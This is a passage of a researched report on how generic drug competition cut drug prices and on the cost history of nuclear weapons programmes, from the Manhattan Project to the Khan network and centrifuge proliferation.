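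The share has kept growing. According to the Association for Accessible Medicines' *2026 Savings Report* (2026), generics filled 89% of American prescriptions in 2025 but accounted for only 11.6% of spending on prescription drugs. That works out to about $27 for each generic prescription and $1,660 for each brand-name one. The association represents generic makers, and its figure for total drug spending, $910 billion, is far above the $606 billion in IQVIA's *US medicine use climbs amid continued affordability and access challenges* (2026). IQVIA counts what manufacturers receive after discounts, which are large for brand-name drugs. But even if IQVIA's total included all $106 billion that the association counts as generic spending, generics would make up only about 17% of it.

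The Act does not explain all of this growth. By 1980 most states had passed laws that let pharmacists give patients a generic when the doctor had prescribed a brand. The public programme Medicaid and many private insurers also encouraged generics. These changes affected which version patients got when both were available, so they are a plausible cause of much of the rise in generics' share. They explain less of the first two rows of the table, because most of the state laws were already in force in 1983, when nearly two-thirds of the best-selling off-patent drugs in Cook's comparison still had no generic.

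The Act did little to make the first copy of a typical drug arrive sooner. It cut the wait after patent expiry by about three years, but longer patents and data exclusivity delayed copying by an average of 2.8 years. Cook concluded that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The larger change was that many more drugs were copied, often by several makers, and the copies won customers faster.

Cook estimated that the growth of generics lowered the average profit from selling a new drug, before research costs, by about 12%. Brand-name companies still spent more on research, which rose from 14.7% of their sales in 1983 to 19.4% in 1995. They might have spent even more without generic competition, but the Act did not make new drugs unprofitable in general.

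### Prices and the number of makers

In an FDA analysis, *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, Conrad and Lutter (2019) measured how generic prices vary with the number of manufacturers. They studied 181 products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017, counting each strength and form of a drug separately. They compared each product's average generic price, month by month, with the average brand price in the three months before the first generic appeared. They did this using both the prices manufacturers report to the government and wholesalers' invoices to pharmacies.

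| Generic makers | Median price as a share of the old brand price, manufacturers' reports | Median price as a share of the old brand price, pharmacy invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 70% |
| 2 | 47% | 56% |
| 3 | 32% | 45% |
| 4 | 21% | 27% |
| 5 | 14% | 15% |
| 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 1% | 2% |

The steepest price drops are uncommon. In 61% of the monthly observations, a product had only one or two generic makers. Neither price measure includes the rebates that brand-name companies pay to insurers, so the real savings may be smaller.

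The table also cannot show that adding nine makers would cut a price from 61% to 1% of the brand's. Drugs with ten makers tend to be popular, and popular drugs may be cheaper to make because they are made in bulk. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), a study by ASPE, the research office of the US health department, partly addresses this by following each drug as its number of makers changes. It uses data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and finds smaller falls of about 20% with three makers and 70% to 80% with ten or more. The falls may be smaller partly because Medicare data record what insurers pay pharmacies, which includes the pharmacy's margin.

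How far prices fall therefore depends heavily on the number of patients. In ASPE's study, 60% of the drugs had fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month, and these drugs attracted only about three makers on average. Among drugs whose first generic arrived between 2016 and 2019, the generic cost 66% of the brand price in these small markets, compared with 39% in medium-sized ones.

### Further patents and payments to wait

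A drug can have many patents besides the one on its active ingredient, for example on a coating, a crystal form or a new use. Until 2003, a brand-name company could sometimes get a new 30-month delay by listing another patent after a challenge had begun. Congress then generally allowed only one delay, and let a copier sued by the brand-name company ask a court to remove a wrongly listed patent. Brand-name companies defend later patents as rewards for real improvements, and point out that rivals may copy the older version once its patents end. But by then doctors may already have moved patients to the new version.

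An original maker can also pay a challenger to wait. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from a drug without competition. If a challenger entered, the price would fall, and the company would earn $400 million and the challenger $200 million. The company could instead pay the challenger $300 million to stay out for a year and keep $700 million. Both companies would earn more than by competing, while patients and insurers would go on paying the high price. When the challenger also holds the right to the 180 days, its delay can keep other generics off the market too.

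The Supreme Court considered such a deal in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone treatment AndroGel, had sued Actavis over a patent. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to wait until 2015 to sell its generic version, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Solvay paid it between $19 million and $30 million a year. Solvay's side argued that a settlement was lawful if it kept rivals out for no longer than the patent would have. The Court rejected this defence but declined to presume that such payments are illegal. Judges must weigh each deal's effect on competition, and a large unexplained payment can suggest that the company doubted its patent would hold up in court.

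Buyers of Lipitor made a similar accusation against Pfizer and Ranbaxy. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the buyers, notes that the original patent expired on 24 March 2010, more than 20 months before the first generic. In an appeals court opinion on the case, Judge Shwartz describes a much shorter alleged delay, lasting several months beyond the end of the disputed patent protection. Pfizer dropped an unrelated legal claim against Ranbaxy, which the buyers alleged was an indirect payment. In 2017 the court held that this could count as a payment under *Actavis*. A judge approved a $93 million settlement with buyers in 2024.

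Pfizer and Ranbaxy replied that deals like theirs were "commonplace", according to Law360's *Pfizer Wants Justices to Review Lipitor Antitrust Ruling* (2017). Samp argued in *Third Circuit Antitrust Decision Makes Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes Nearly Impossible to Settle* that companies could hardly settle any patent case if dropping another claim counted as a payment. This argument has some merit, because each side gives something up in almost every settlement. A settlement can also help buyers if the patent is valid and the generic arrives before it expires. But a company with a strong patent has little reason to pay a challenger much more than it would save in legal costs.

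Authorised generics are harder to judge because they give patients a cheaper option immediately but take sales from the first challenger during its 180 days. GaBI Online's *Can generic competition succeed at reducing cost of atorvastatin?* reports a warning that Pfizer's deal with Watson, together with Pfizer's discounts to insurers and patients, could discourage other makers and prevent the usual fall in price, but atorvastatin's price fell anyway.

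The brand-name industry's broader defence is that high prices are temporary. PhRMA, its trade association, says in the presentation *Prescription Medicines Costs in Context* (2026) that medicines, unlike the rest of health care, decrease in cost over time. This is true of most tablets with several generic makers. But how long patients must wait for lower prices depends on the patents and settlements that the critics object to.

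### Medicines that are harder to copy

Biological medicines, which manufacturers produce in living cells, are difficult to copy even when copying is legal. Their molecules are much larger than those in an ordinary tablet, and small changes in the manufacturing process can alter them, so a rival cannot simply show that it has made the same substance. In 2010 Congress therefore created a separate route for "biosimilars", which must be highly similar to the original with no meaningful difference in safety or effect. It gave the original makers 12 years of exclusivity, compared with five for conventional new drugs.

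In 2009 the FTC estimated that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop, compared with three to five years and $1 million to $5 million for an ordinary generic. It expected only two or three biosimilars for each drug, at prices 10% to 30% below the original's.

According to Long's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, the first biosimilar approval did not come until March 2015, five years after the law passed. The approved product was a version of filgrastim, a drug for cancer patients that had been on the market since 1991. The Association for Accessible Medicines (2025) credits biosimilars with $20.2 billion in savings in 2024, about 4% of the savings it attributes to generics and biosimilars together.

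The arthritis drug Humira shows how slowly buyers can switch. Biosimilars reached the American market in January 2023, twenty years after Humira's approval, and had about 2% of its market at the end of that year. Generics of Lipitor had taken more than half of that drug's market in little more than a week. Humira's biosimilars were slower partly because its maker held many patents and paid rebates to insurers that kept Humira on their lists of covered drugs, and because pharmacists could not freely substitute most of the biosimilars. Without these barriers, the cost of developing a biosimilar would still keep the number of makers low, and even ordinary generics rarely get very cheap with only two or three makers.

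### The same drug in different countries

Patent law differs between countries, so the same medicine can become cheap in one place years before another. In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 from the original makers. India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so its companies could legally copy the drugs by other methods. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. In the United States, generic versions of all three drugs did not become available until about 2012.

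Indian companies could sell the drugs for $350 rather than $10,000 without any new manufacturing technique, because they already knew how to make them cheaply and their law allowed the sales. Prices kept falling, and health programmes in poor countries now pay less than $50 a year for a better combination. Larger orders, competition and more efficient chemistry contributed to this later fall.

World Trade Organization rules required India to introduce patents on medicines in 2005. Companies there therefore usually cannot copy later drugs until the Indian patents expire. The Indian patent on semaglutide, for example, the ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic and weight-loss drug Wegovy, expired in March 2026. *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) describes how cheaper versions were changing obesity treatment in India by June.

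Canada got generic semaglutide in the same year for a different reason. Novo Nordisk had let its Canadian patent lapse by not paying a small annual fee, so only data protection kept copies out until January 2026. By late June the health ministry had approved three generics, including the first for weight loss, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss* (2026). Reuters' *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry* (2026) reported another approval in July. Brazilian regulators have approved a version from the Indian company Dr Reddy's, according to the Free Press Journal's *Dr Reddy's Gets Brazil Approval For Generic Ozempic Diabetes Drug*. The main American patent runs until about 2032. Ozempic was first approved in 2017, so the lag before generics is about eight years in Canada and will probably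 be nearly twice that in the United States.

Making a copy legal does not guarantee that patients can get it. In *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, Verma (2026) argues that drug companies will make access difficult in poorer countries even when cheaper versions exist.

### Shortages and very low prices

Competition can push the price of an old drug so low that few companies want to make it. A working paper by Berndt, Conti and Murphy, described in Policy & Medicine's *New Research Published on Generic Competition*, found that competition between generic makers weakened over time and prices rose, and suggested that shortages could follow. By the end of the 2007 to 2016 period, the median generic had only two makers and 40% had just one, according to a report on the paper by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

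With so few makers, a problem at one factory can leave patients without treatment. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious faults at an Indian factory that made about half of the American supply of cisplatin, an old and cheap cancer drug. The factory stopped production, and by early 2023 hospitals were short of cisplatin. Other makers had little spare capacity, because such a cheap drug does not earn enough to cover the cost of idle equipment.

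The Association for Accessible Medicines' *2025 Savings Report* (2025) argues that three decades of falling prices have made shortages more likely. The association is not neutral, since generic makers would benefit from higher prices, but Conrad and Lutter also accept that very low prices may sometimes be connected with shortages. Low prices alone don't cause shortages, since many cheap tablets remain easy to get. The risk is greatest for sterile injections like cisplatin, which are hard to make and which few factories can produce.

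### How much of the fall in price came from law

Lipitor gives a rough answer for ordinary tablets. CVS charged about $5 a tablet in December 2011. Medical Xpress reported that a tablet barely cost a dime to make, or 2% of that price. Passing on the savings from free manufacturing would therefore have cut the price by only 2%. Nearly all of the fall to a few cents came from competition, which the law had held back until November 2011 and then made easy.

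Technology also mattered. Chemists had learned to make atorvastatin cheaply years before anyone else could sell it, and simple blood tests could show that a copy matched the original. There is no equally cheap way to copy biological medicines, and changing the law in 2010 had a much smaller effect on their prices.

Generic Lipitor arrived almost 15 years after the original because of patents, a settlement and the FDA's power to keep unapproved copies off the market. Any plan for timed exclusivity in AI would need a similar way to stop early copies.

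## Cost accounts: the Manhattan Project and later nuclear programmes

Most generic drugs are cheap to produce, but production has been the main expense for nuclear weapons. The United States had spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1945. A cost study at Brookings, a research institution in Washington, breaks down this spending.

| Site or activity | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
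|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Brookings converts the total to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Adjusting for consumer prices, which rose less than the index Brookings used, gives about $17 billion. Either way, the project was a small part of the cost of the war. Although it employed about 125,000 people at its peak, up to August 1945 it cost less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

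Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made fissile material, took 84% of the Manhattan Project's money, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4%. These shares show which part of the work needed huge factories, but they are a poor guide to how hard the design was. Los Alamos employed some of the best physicists in the world, but employing physicists costs much less than building factories.

South Africa, which built a small arsenal in secret, provides better evidence that material was the bottleneck. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, its engineers had finished a device by mid-1977 but had no uranium to put in it. They waited until the second half of 1979 for enough material. The institute notes that design work was ahead of material production in other countries too.

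### The price of not knowing which method would work

In 1942 nobody knew which way of making fissile material would succeed in time, so the project's leaders paid for several at once. Oak Ridge had three plants that enriched uranium by different methods: K-25 ($512 million), Y-12 ($478 million) and S-50 ($16 million). Hanford made plutonium, and the heavy water plants were a backup in case Hanford's type of reactor failed. These five items cost $1.42 billion, three-quarters of the project's total cost.

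Two of the three bombs that the United States exploded in 1945 used plutonium. With perfect foresight, the project could have skipped the uranium plants and the heavy water, and saved about $1.03 billion, or 55% of its spending. This figure is an upper limit on the cost of uncertainty, because the three uranium plants supplied the Hiroshima bomb, the operators eventually used them together, and the two large plants kept working after the war.

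Brookings' average of $5 billion per bomb (in 1996 dollars) divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs that existed by then. Most of that money went on plants that kept producing material, so each further bomb cost far less than the average.

### What later programmes cost

Most of the available figures for the 1950s and 1960s come from Smith's *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a declassified article on how American intelligence analysts estimated foreign spending. The table converts each figure to 1996 dollars using consumer prices.

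| Country | Start of work and first bomb | What the figure covers | Cost at the time | In 1996 dollars | Share of national income | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Whole project to end of 1945 | $1.89 billion | $17 billion | About 0.2% | Good |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Whole nuclear programme to mid-1965 | 19 billion rubles | About $150 billion | 1.1% (mid-1960s) | Weak, and covers far more than a first bomb |
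| Britain | 1947–1952 | Spending to 1951 | About £100 million | $1.7–2.4 billion | Under 0.2% | Weak |
| France | 1946–1960 | Whole nuclear programme before the first test | $1.1 billion | $6 billion | 0.6% (1960) | Fairly good |
| China | 1955–1964 | Whole nuclear programme to end of 1964 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Unknown | Very weak |
| South Africa | 1971–1979 | Six weapons, completed by 1989 | 680 million rand | $0.3–1.7 billion | Under 0.3% | Official, but unclear what it includes |

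Pakistan and North Korea have never published accounts of their first bombs. Pakistan began work in 1972 and first tested in 1998, though it could probably have built a weapon in the 1980s. North Korea first tested in 2006. Current spending is the nearest substitute. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that in 2025 Pakistan spent $1.5 billion on its arsenal, about 10% of its military budget, and North Korea $656 million, about 6%. These are the costs of keeping and expanding an arsenal, so they are a poor guide to the cost of developing a first bomb.

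France has the best records after the United States, because its government published budgets and annual reports. By the end of 1964 it had spent 19 billion francs on all nuclear work, and Smith had to estimate only about 1% of that sum. Spending on the whole programme rose from 0.6% of national income in 1960 to 1.3% in 1965, which Smith considered well within the country's means.

The Chinese figure is almost guesswork. Analysts identified installations mainly from aerial photographs and used the costs of similar Western plants to estimate an investment of at least $500 million to $600 million. They then assumed the same ratio of running costs to investment as in Western programmes, which brought the total to about $1 billion. Smith calls this estimate less precise than those for any other country, and the true cost could be several times higher.

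The British figure rests mainly on a complaint by Winston Churchill, who returned to office in 1951 and asked how the previous government had found £100 million for atomic work without telling Parliament. The figure leaves out spending in the last year before the first test.

### South Africa's two budgets

Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and oversaw the dismantling of the country's nuclear weapons, put the weapons programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years. He used the figure to argue that expense would not stop a reasonably advanced industrial country from building simple nuclear weapons.

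Only a small part of this money paid for designing and building the weapons. Armscor, the state arms company, spent about 10 million rand a year on that work in the early 1980s and 20 million to 25 million a year by the end. It also spent 36 million rand on new and upgraded buildings. The staff grew from about 100 to 300. Only about half of the 300 worked directly on weapons, and the rest handled administration and security.

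If Armscor's budget rose evenly between 1981 and 1989, it added up to roughly 145 million rand, or 180 million with the buildings, which is about a quarter of Stumpf's total. Most of the other 500 million would then have gone on enriched uranium, a split similar to the American one.

But it is unclear how much of the cost of the uranium the total includes. Construction of the pilot enrichment plant began in 1971 and the last weapons date from the late 1980s, so a ten-year period cannot cover both. The plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for a power station, and its engineers used what they learned to build a much larger civilian plant. Stumpf does not show how he divided these costs.

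### Why the totals are hard to compare

Shared civilian plants cause the same difficulty in larger programmes. Of the 19 billion francs that France had spent on nuclear work by 1964, about 6.5 billion came from the defence budget and 2.5 billion was clearly civilian. The other 10 billion paid for mines, laboratories and reactors that served both purposes. Smith attributed 6 billion of that to the military, but admitted that this share depended heavily on assumptions about each activity. On the same basis, France had spent only about 2.7 billion francs (about $550 million) for military purposes before its first test in February 1960, half of the $1.1 billion it spent on all nuclear work in the same period.

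A country's total nuclear spending may therefore show very little about weapons. West Germany had spent $850 million on nuclear research and technology by the end of 1964, nearly as much as France had spent before its first test, but had no weapons programme. India had spent only $220 million, yet Smith judged that it already had every facility it needed to make the material for a small weapons programme.

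The choice of exchange rate can change a total even more. Stumpf converted rand to dollars at the 1995 rate, after the rand had lost most of its value. One rand was worth about $1.28 in 1980 and $0.38 in 1989. At the rates of the time, 680 million rand was worth between $260 million and $870 million, depending on when South Africa spent it. Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80 in 1949, in the middle of its programme, so £100 million was worth between $280 million and $403 million.

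Soviet prices were even harder to work with, because no single exchange rate fitted them. American analysts found that a dollar's worth of construction and equipment cost about 5 rubles in 1955 prices, while a dollar's worth of operating expenses cost about 10. At these two rates, the Soviet programme to mid-1965 cost about $25 billion in 1955 dollars. Using only one rate would give anything from $19 billion to $38 billion.

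When a nuclear programme receives foreign help, another country bears part of the cost. The Chinese total includes equipment and technical assistance that the Soviet Union gave before 1960, so China itself paid less than the total. South Africa sent staff to Europe and the United States for training in the 1950s and 1960s, and received a research reactor from the Americans. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and took home what they had learned.

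Stolen knowledge also made later nuclear programmes cheaper. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which then did not have to repeat some of the research that American taxpayers had already funded. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took knowledge of uranium enrichment from his work in the Netherlands to Pakistan. No account estimates how much money either country saved.

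Most of these totals also leave out the means of delivering a bomb. Brookings excludes $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent adapting 46 bombers and training their crews. The larger omission is the B-29 bomber itself, which cost about $3 billion at the time to develop and build, considerably more than the Manhattan Project. South Africa adapted a type of bomber it already owned.

### Erickson's estimate for a small arsenal

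Erickson (2001) estimated in *Economic and Technological Trends Affecting Nuclear Nonproliferation* that a state's first few usable weapons might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. For a country with a national income of $100 billion a year, that would be 0.1% to 1% of income for ten years. Erickson, who worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought that much smaller economies could not afford the kinds of programme states had used so far.

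The range is a rough guide at best. Its only cited source is one page of a 1998 article about India's nuclear doctrine, and a tenfold range can fit very different programmes. The British, French and Chinese figures all fall inside it. South Africa casts doubt on the $100 billion income threshold. It built six weapons, although by Erickson's own figures its economy in the 1980s was only about a third of that size.

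Erickson expected the cost to keep falling. Material had always been the main expense, and newer enrichment methods were expected to need less electricity and smaller plants. Repeating research would also be cheaper than doing it for the first time. The United States had spent about $1.3 billion over 20 years developing one of these enrichment methods, much of it on learning which components worked, and a follower with good documentation could skip many of the failures. As manufacturing spread, more countries would have managers who could run a large technical project.

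Economic growth would also make a programme of constant cost easier to afford, but only slowly. At 3% a year, national income takes about 24 years to double.

These are reasons to expect lower costs rather than measured savings. The Americans abandoned the new method before building a full-scale plant, so its savings were only projected. Erickson also warned that proliferation could speed up in the following decades, but since 2001 only North Korea has become a nuclear-armed state.

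### The cost of a modern arsenal

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that operating and modernising the American arsenal, today's leading edge, will cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion at today's consumer prices, so the United States expects to spend that much on its arsenal roughly every four and a half months.

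| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and maintaining forces | $357 billion |
| New and modernised missiles, submarines, aircraft and warheads | $309 billion |
| Modernising command, communications and early warning | $79 billion |
| Modernising laboratories and weapons factories | $72 billion |
| Allowance for cost overruns | $129 billion |

Excluding the allowance for overruns, the Energy Department, which is responsible for the warheads and their materials, accounts for only 30% of the budget. The Defense Department spends the rest, mostly on submarines, missiles, bombers and the systems that control them. By contrast, material made up almost all of the Manhattan Project's recorded costs, which did not include the aircraft.

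The projections have risen quickly. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* estimated $494 billion, up from $400 billion for the decade beginning in 2017. *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* estimated $756 billion. Part of the increase is inflation, and part arises because each new projection drops two early, cheaper years and adds two later ones. The latest edition's total is $190 billion higher still, and that shift in years explains $65 billion of the difference. Most of the rest comes from higher costs in the years that both editions cover, above all for Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

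More recent budget requests are higher again. The Pentagon's nuclear request for 2027 is $71.4 billion (Liang, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, 2026), and the Energy Department wants another $27.4 billion for weapons (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026). Together that is almost $99 billion, while CBO had expected yearly budgets to peak at $91 billion in 2031, not counting overruns. The two totals may not cover exactly the same programmes, and Congress does not have to grant the requests.

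Even these figures probably understate the final cost. CBO's estimate excludes the large increase that a government review of Sentinel identified. The Air Force promised a new estimate for the summer of 2026, but it was still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Liang reports that the Navy's estimate for twelve new Columbia-class submarines has grown by 16% in two years to $146.4 billion, or about $12 billion each.

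Much of this money replaces old equipment. The United States went decades without fielding new nuclear weapons or delivery systems, and nearly all of its existing ones now need replacement or refurbishment. The spending therefore mainly keeps the country in the leading group, rather than steadily raising record performance as spending on new supercomputers does.

Other countries' arsenals cost much less than the American one. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, of which the United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight combined and about 105 times as much as North Korea. ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its figure for the United States is close to CBO's $66 billion for the same year. Its estimate of $13.5 billion for China is much less reliable, because ICAN simply assumes that nuclear weapons take 4% of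 Chinese military spending.

### How much cheaper later bombs were

Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the Manhattan Project cost about three times as much as all French nuclear work before France's first test, seven to ten times the incomplete figure for Britain's programme, and ten to fifty times as much as South Africa's six weapons. These ratios overstate how much cheaper the technology itself became, because the Americans also paid for speed, large plants and pursuing several methods at once.

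Hanford, Los Alamos, general research, overhead and the Oak Ridge laboratory that supported the plutonium work together cost about $600 million. All the special materials bring the total to $700 million, or $5 billion to $6 billion in 1996 dollars. By this rough calculation, a Manhattan Project that pursued only plutonium would have cost about as much as the whole French programme up to its first test, and about twice as much as the military part of that programme. Knowing which method to choose may have saved later states more money than any improvement in the methods.

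Followers could pay more than the leader for similar equipment. France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte cost more than $1 billion, which Smith found was 25% to 50% more, after adjusting for inflation, than early American plants of about the same capacity. The Americans later built much larger plants, which cost less per unit of capacity, but France did not need enough enriched uranium to do the same.

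Later nuclear states saved money partly by taking longer. The United States had a bomb about three years after the project began in earnest. South Africa took eight years from the start of its enrichment plant, and then completed less than one weapon a year. Its small plant and staff could not have produced several bombs within three years.

Even if better technique explained the whole difference between the American and South African totals, the cost of a small arsenal would have fallen by a factor of only 1.07 to 1.12 a year between 1945 and 1979, compared with 1.4 or more for supercomputer speed. The South African figure is also the lowest in the table and one of the least certain, so the true rate was probably lower.

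Even so, many more countries could afford a first bomb than have built one. Erickson treated a $100 billion economy as the practical minimum for building one. More than fifty economies now exceed that figure, adjusted for inflation, but only nine states have nuclear weapons.

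## An experiment and comparative history: why cheaper bombs did not reach many states

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with modest resources could design a working weapon without access to secrets. American analysts were then worried about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of further states would build the bomb. The Manhattan Project could not show whether physicists less distinguished than those at Los Alamos could have designed one.

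### Three beginners and the open literature

The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists had to design a weapon that, even in small numbers, would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers, but only unclassified information. They communicated with a supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow in conversation might have shown them they were on the right track.

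Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Livermore's experts concluded that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. Dobson and Selden thought their design, which was at the trailing edge by 1967, would work without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, then the leading edge, without testing.

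They had some advantages over the wartime scientists. Researchers had published a lot of relevant physics since 1945, and everyone now knew that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testifying in 1945 that this was the biggest secret of all.

The experiment covered only the design of a bomb, which left out most of the expense and organising. The three physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the factories and workshops it needed, and nobody had to obtain plutonium, make any parts, manage a large workforce or hide the work from other governments. An appendix to their report gives an estimate of about $60 million to build the plutonium plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff.

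The experiment was also a single trial with talented people. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often other teams would fail. The government still withholds the detailed conclusions about the design, so outsiders have to rely on Livermore's verdict.

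### Centrifuges in twenty countries

Because fissile material is the main expense, a cheaper way to make it could matter more than any number of skilled physicists. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and much harder to detect than the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of these countries and used formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, of a type that dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

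The technological barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, in Kemp's account. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. The machines had barely changed since the 1960s, but they had become easier to build because ordinary engineering had improved almost everywhere.

If Kemp is right, fissile material has been a weak choke point for about forty years, at least against a competent state. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he argues that half-century-old technology controls cannot work forever and that governments should address the reasons states want the bomb, for example by reducing the threats those states fear or by making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of prestige. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* interprets this as a call for policy to rely less on restricting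 supply.

The countries Kemp studied had all chosen to work on centrifuges, however, and states that never tried may have been less capable. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation. That is compatible with Kemp's findings, because making the material can be the hardest technical step and still be possible for dozens of governments. The barrier is much higher for a terrorist group without territory or factories.

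### The Khan network and the trouble with buying a programme

A state that could not develop centrifuges might try to buy them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who got Pakistan's centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed proliferation, although people often describe it as a nuclear supermarket that sped proliferation up.

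Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. He uses "diffusion" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the first stage.

| Stage | What happens | What went wrong for Khan and his customers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and some parts were used or broken |
| Adoption | They put it into production | They lacked trained staff, suitable industries and the designers' practical knowledge |
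| Integration | They fit it into a working programme | Pakistan had to change its enrichment plans, and Libya's aims were unclear |
| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Intelligence agencies traced the parts, and governments tightened export controls |

Khan had stolen a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's, but could not make all the parts and had to buy many abroad. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that the Pakistani centrifuge took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves needed two on average. Stolen plans may have saved Pakistan some research, as they did the Soviet Union, but they seem to have slowed it down.

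The plans did not include what Montgomery calls tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Buyers did not know why Urenco's engineers had chosen one material or dimension over another, so they could not easily find the cause when something failed. Khan said the Iranians and Libyans lacked the necessary infrastructure, staff and know-how.

Buying from Khan also exposed his customers. They all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that recognised the parts in one place knew what to look for elsewhere. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted. Knowledge of the design later helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

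North Korea made better use of what it bought. It chose a superior Pakistani centrifuge model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward, but they probably helped North Korea enlarge its stockpile later.

The network's failures are easier to establish than Montgomery's claim that it slowed proliferation overall. The two-year average comes from countries that succeeded on their own, and they may have had stronger industries than Pakistan. Libya might also have failed with a simpler design. Iran had years of trouble with Khan's centrifuge, but by 2025 it had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. The network's customers probably progressed more slowly than they would have with a competent programme of their own, but not all of them could have run one.

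Kemp and Montgomery agree more than their conclusions suggest. Controls and surveillance work best against states that have to buy abroad, which are usually those with the weakest industries. Foreign agencies have much less to find when a capable state works quietly with its own factories. Kemp accepts that technical obstacles can still make things harder for a badly organised state.

Montgomery expects newer technologies, including 3D printing and AI, to have little net effect on nuclear proliferation. For example, AI could help a state develop centrifuge parts quickly, but it could also help analysts find its centrifuge plant. His forecast depends partly on tacit knowledge remaining hard to pass on, and that could change if AI became good at coaching inexperienced engineers.

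### Thirty-one states that considered the bomb

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (sixteen according to another summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Those ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which gave its weapons up. So about two-thirds of the states that explored a programme never got the bomb, and most of those never launched a full programme.

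Sweden could have continued its weapons research, which was well advanced, but it stopped short of building a bomb. It was also among the countries that later developed centrifuges. Montgomery groups Sweden with Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany, which explored the option without a clear enough reason to go further. Kemp thinks most such states were satisfied to have the ability in case they ever needed it. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes how historians have come to see a spectrum of such positions instead of a simple division into nuclear and non-nuclear states. The ability to make fissile material has therefore spread considerably further than the weapons.

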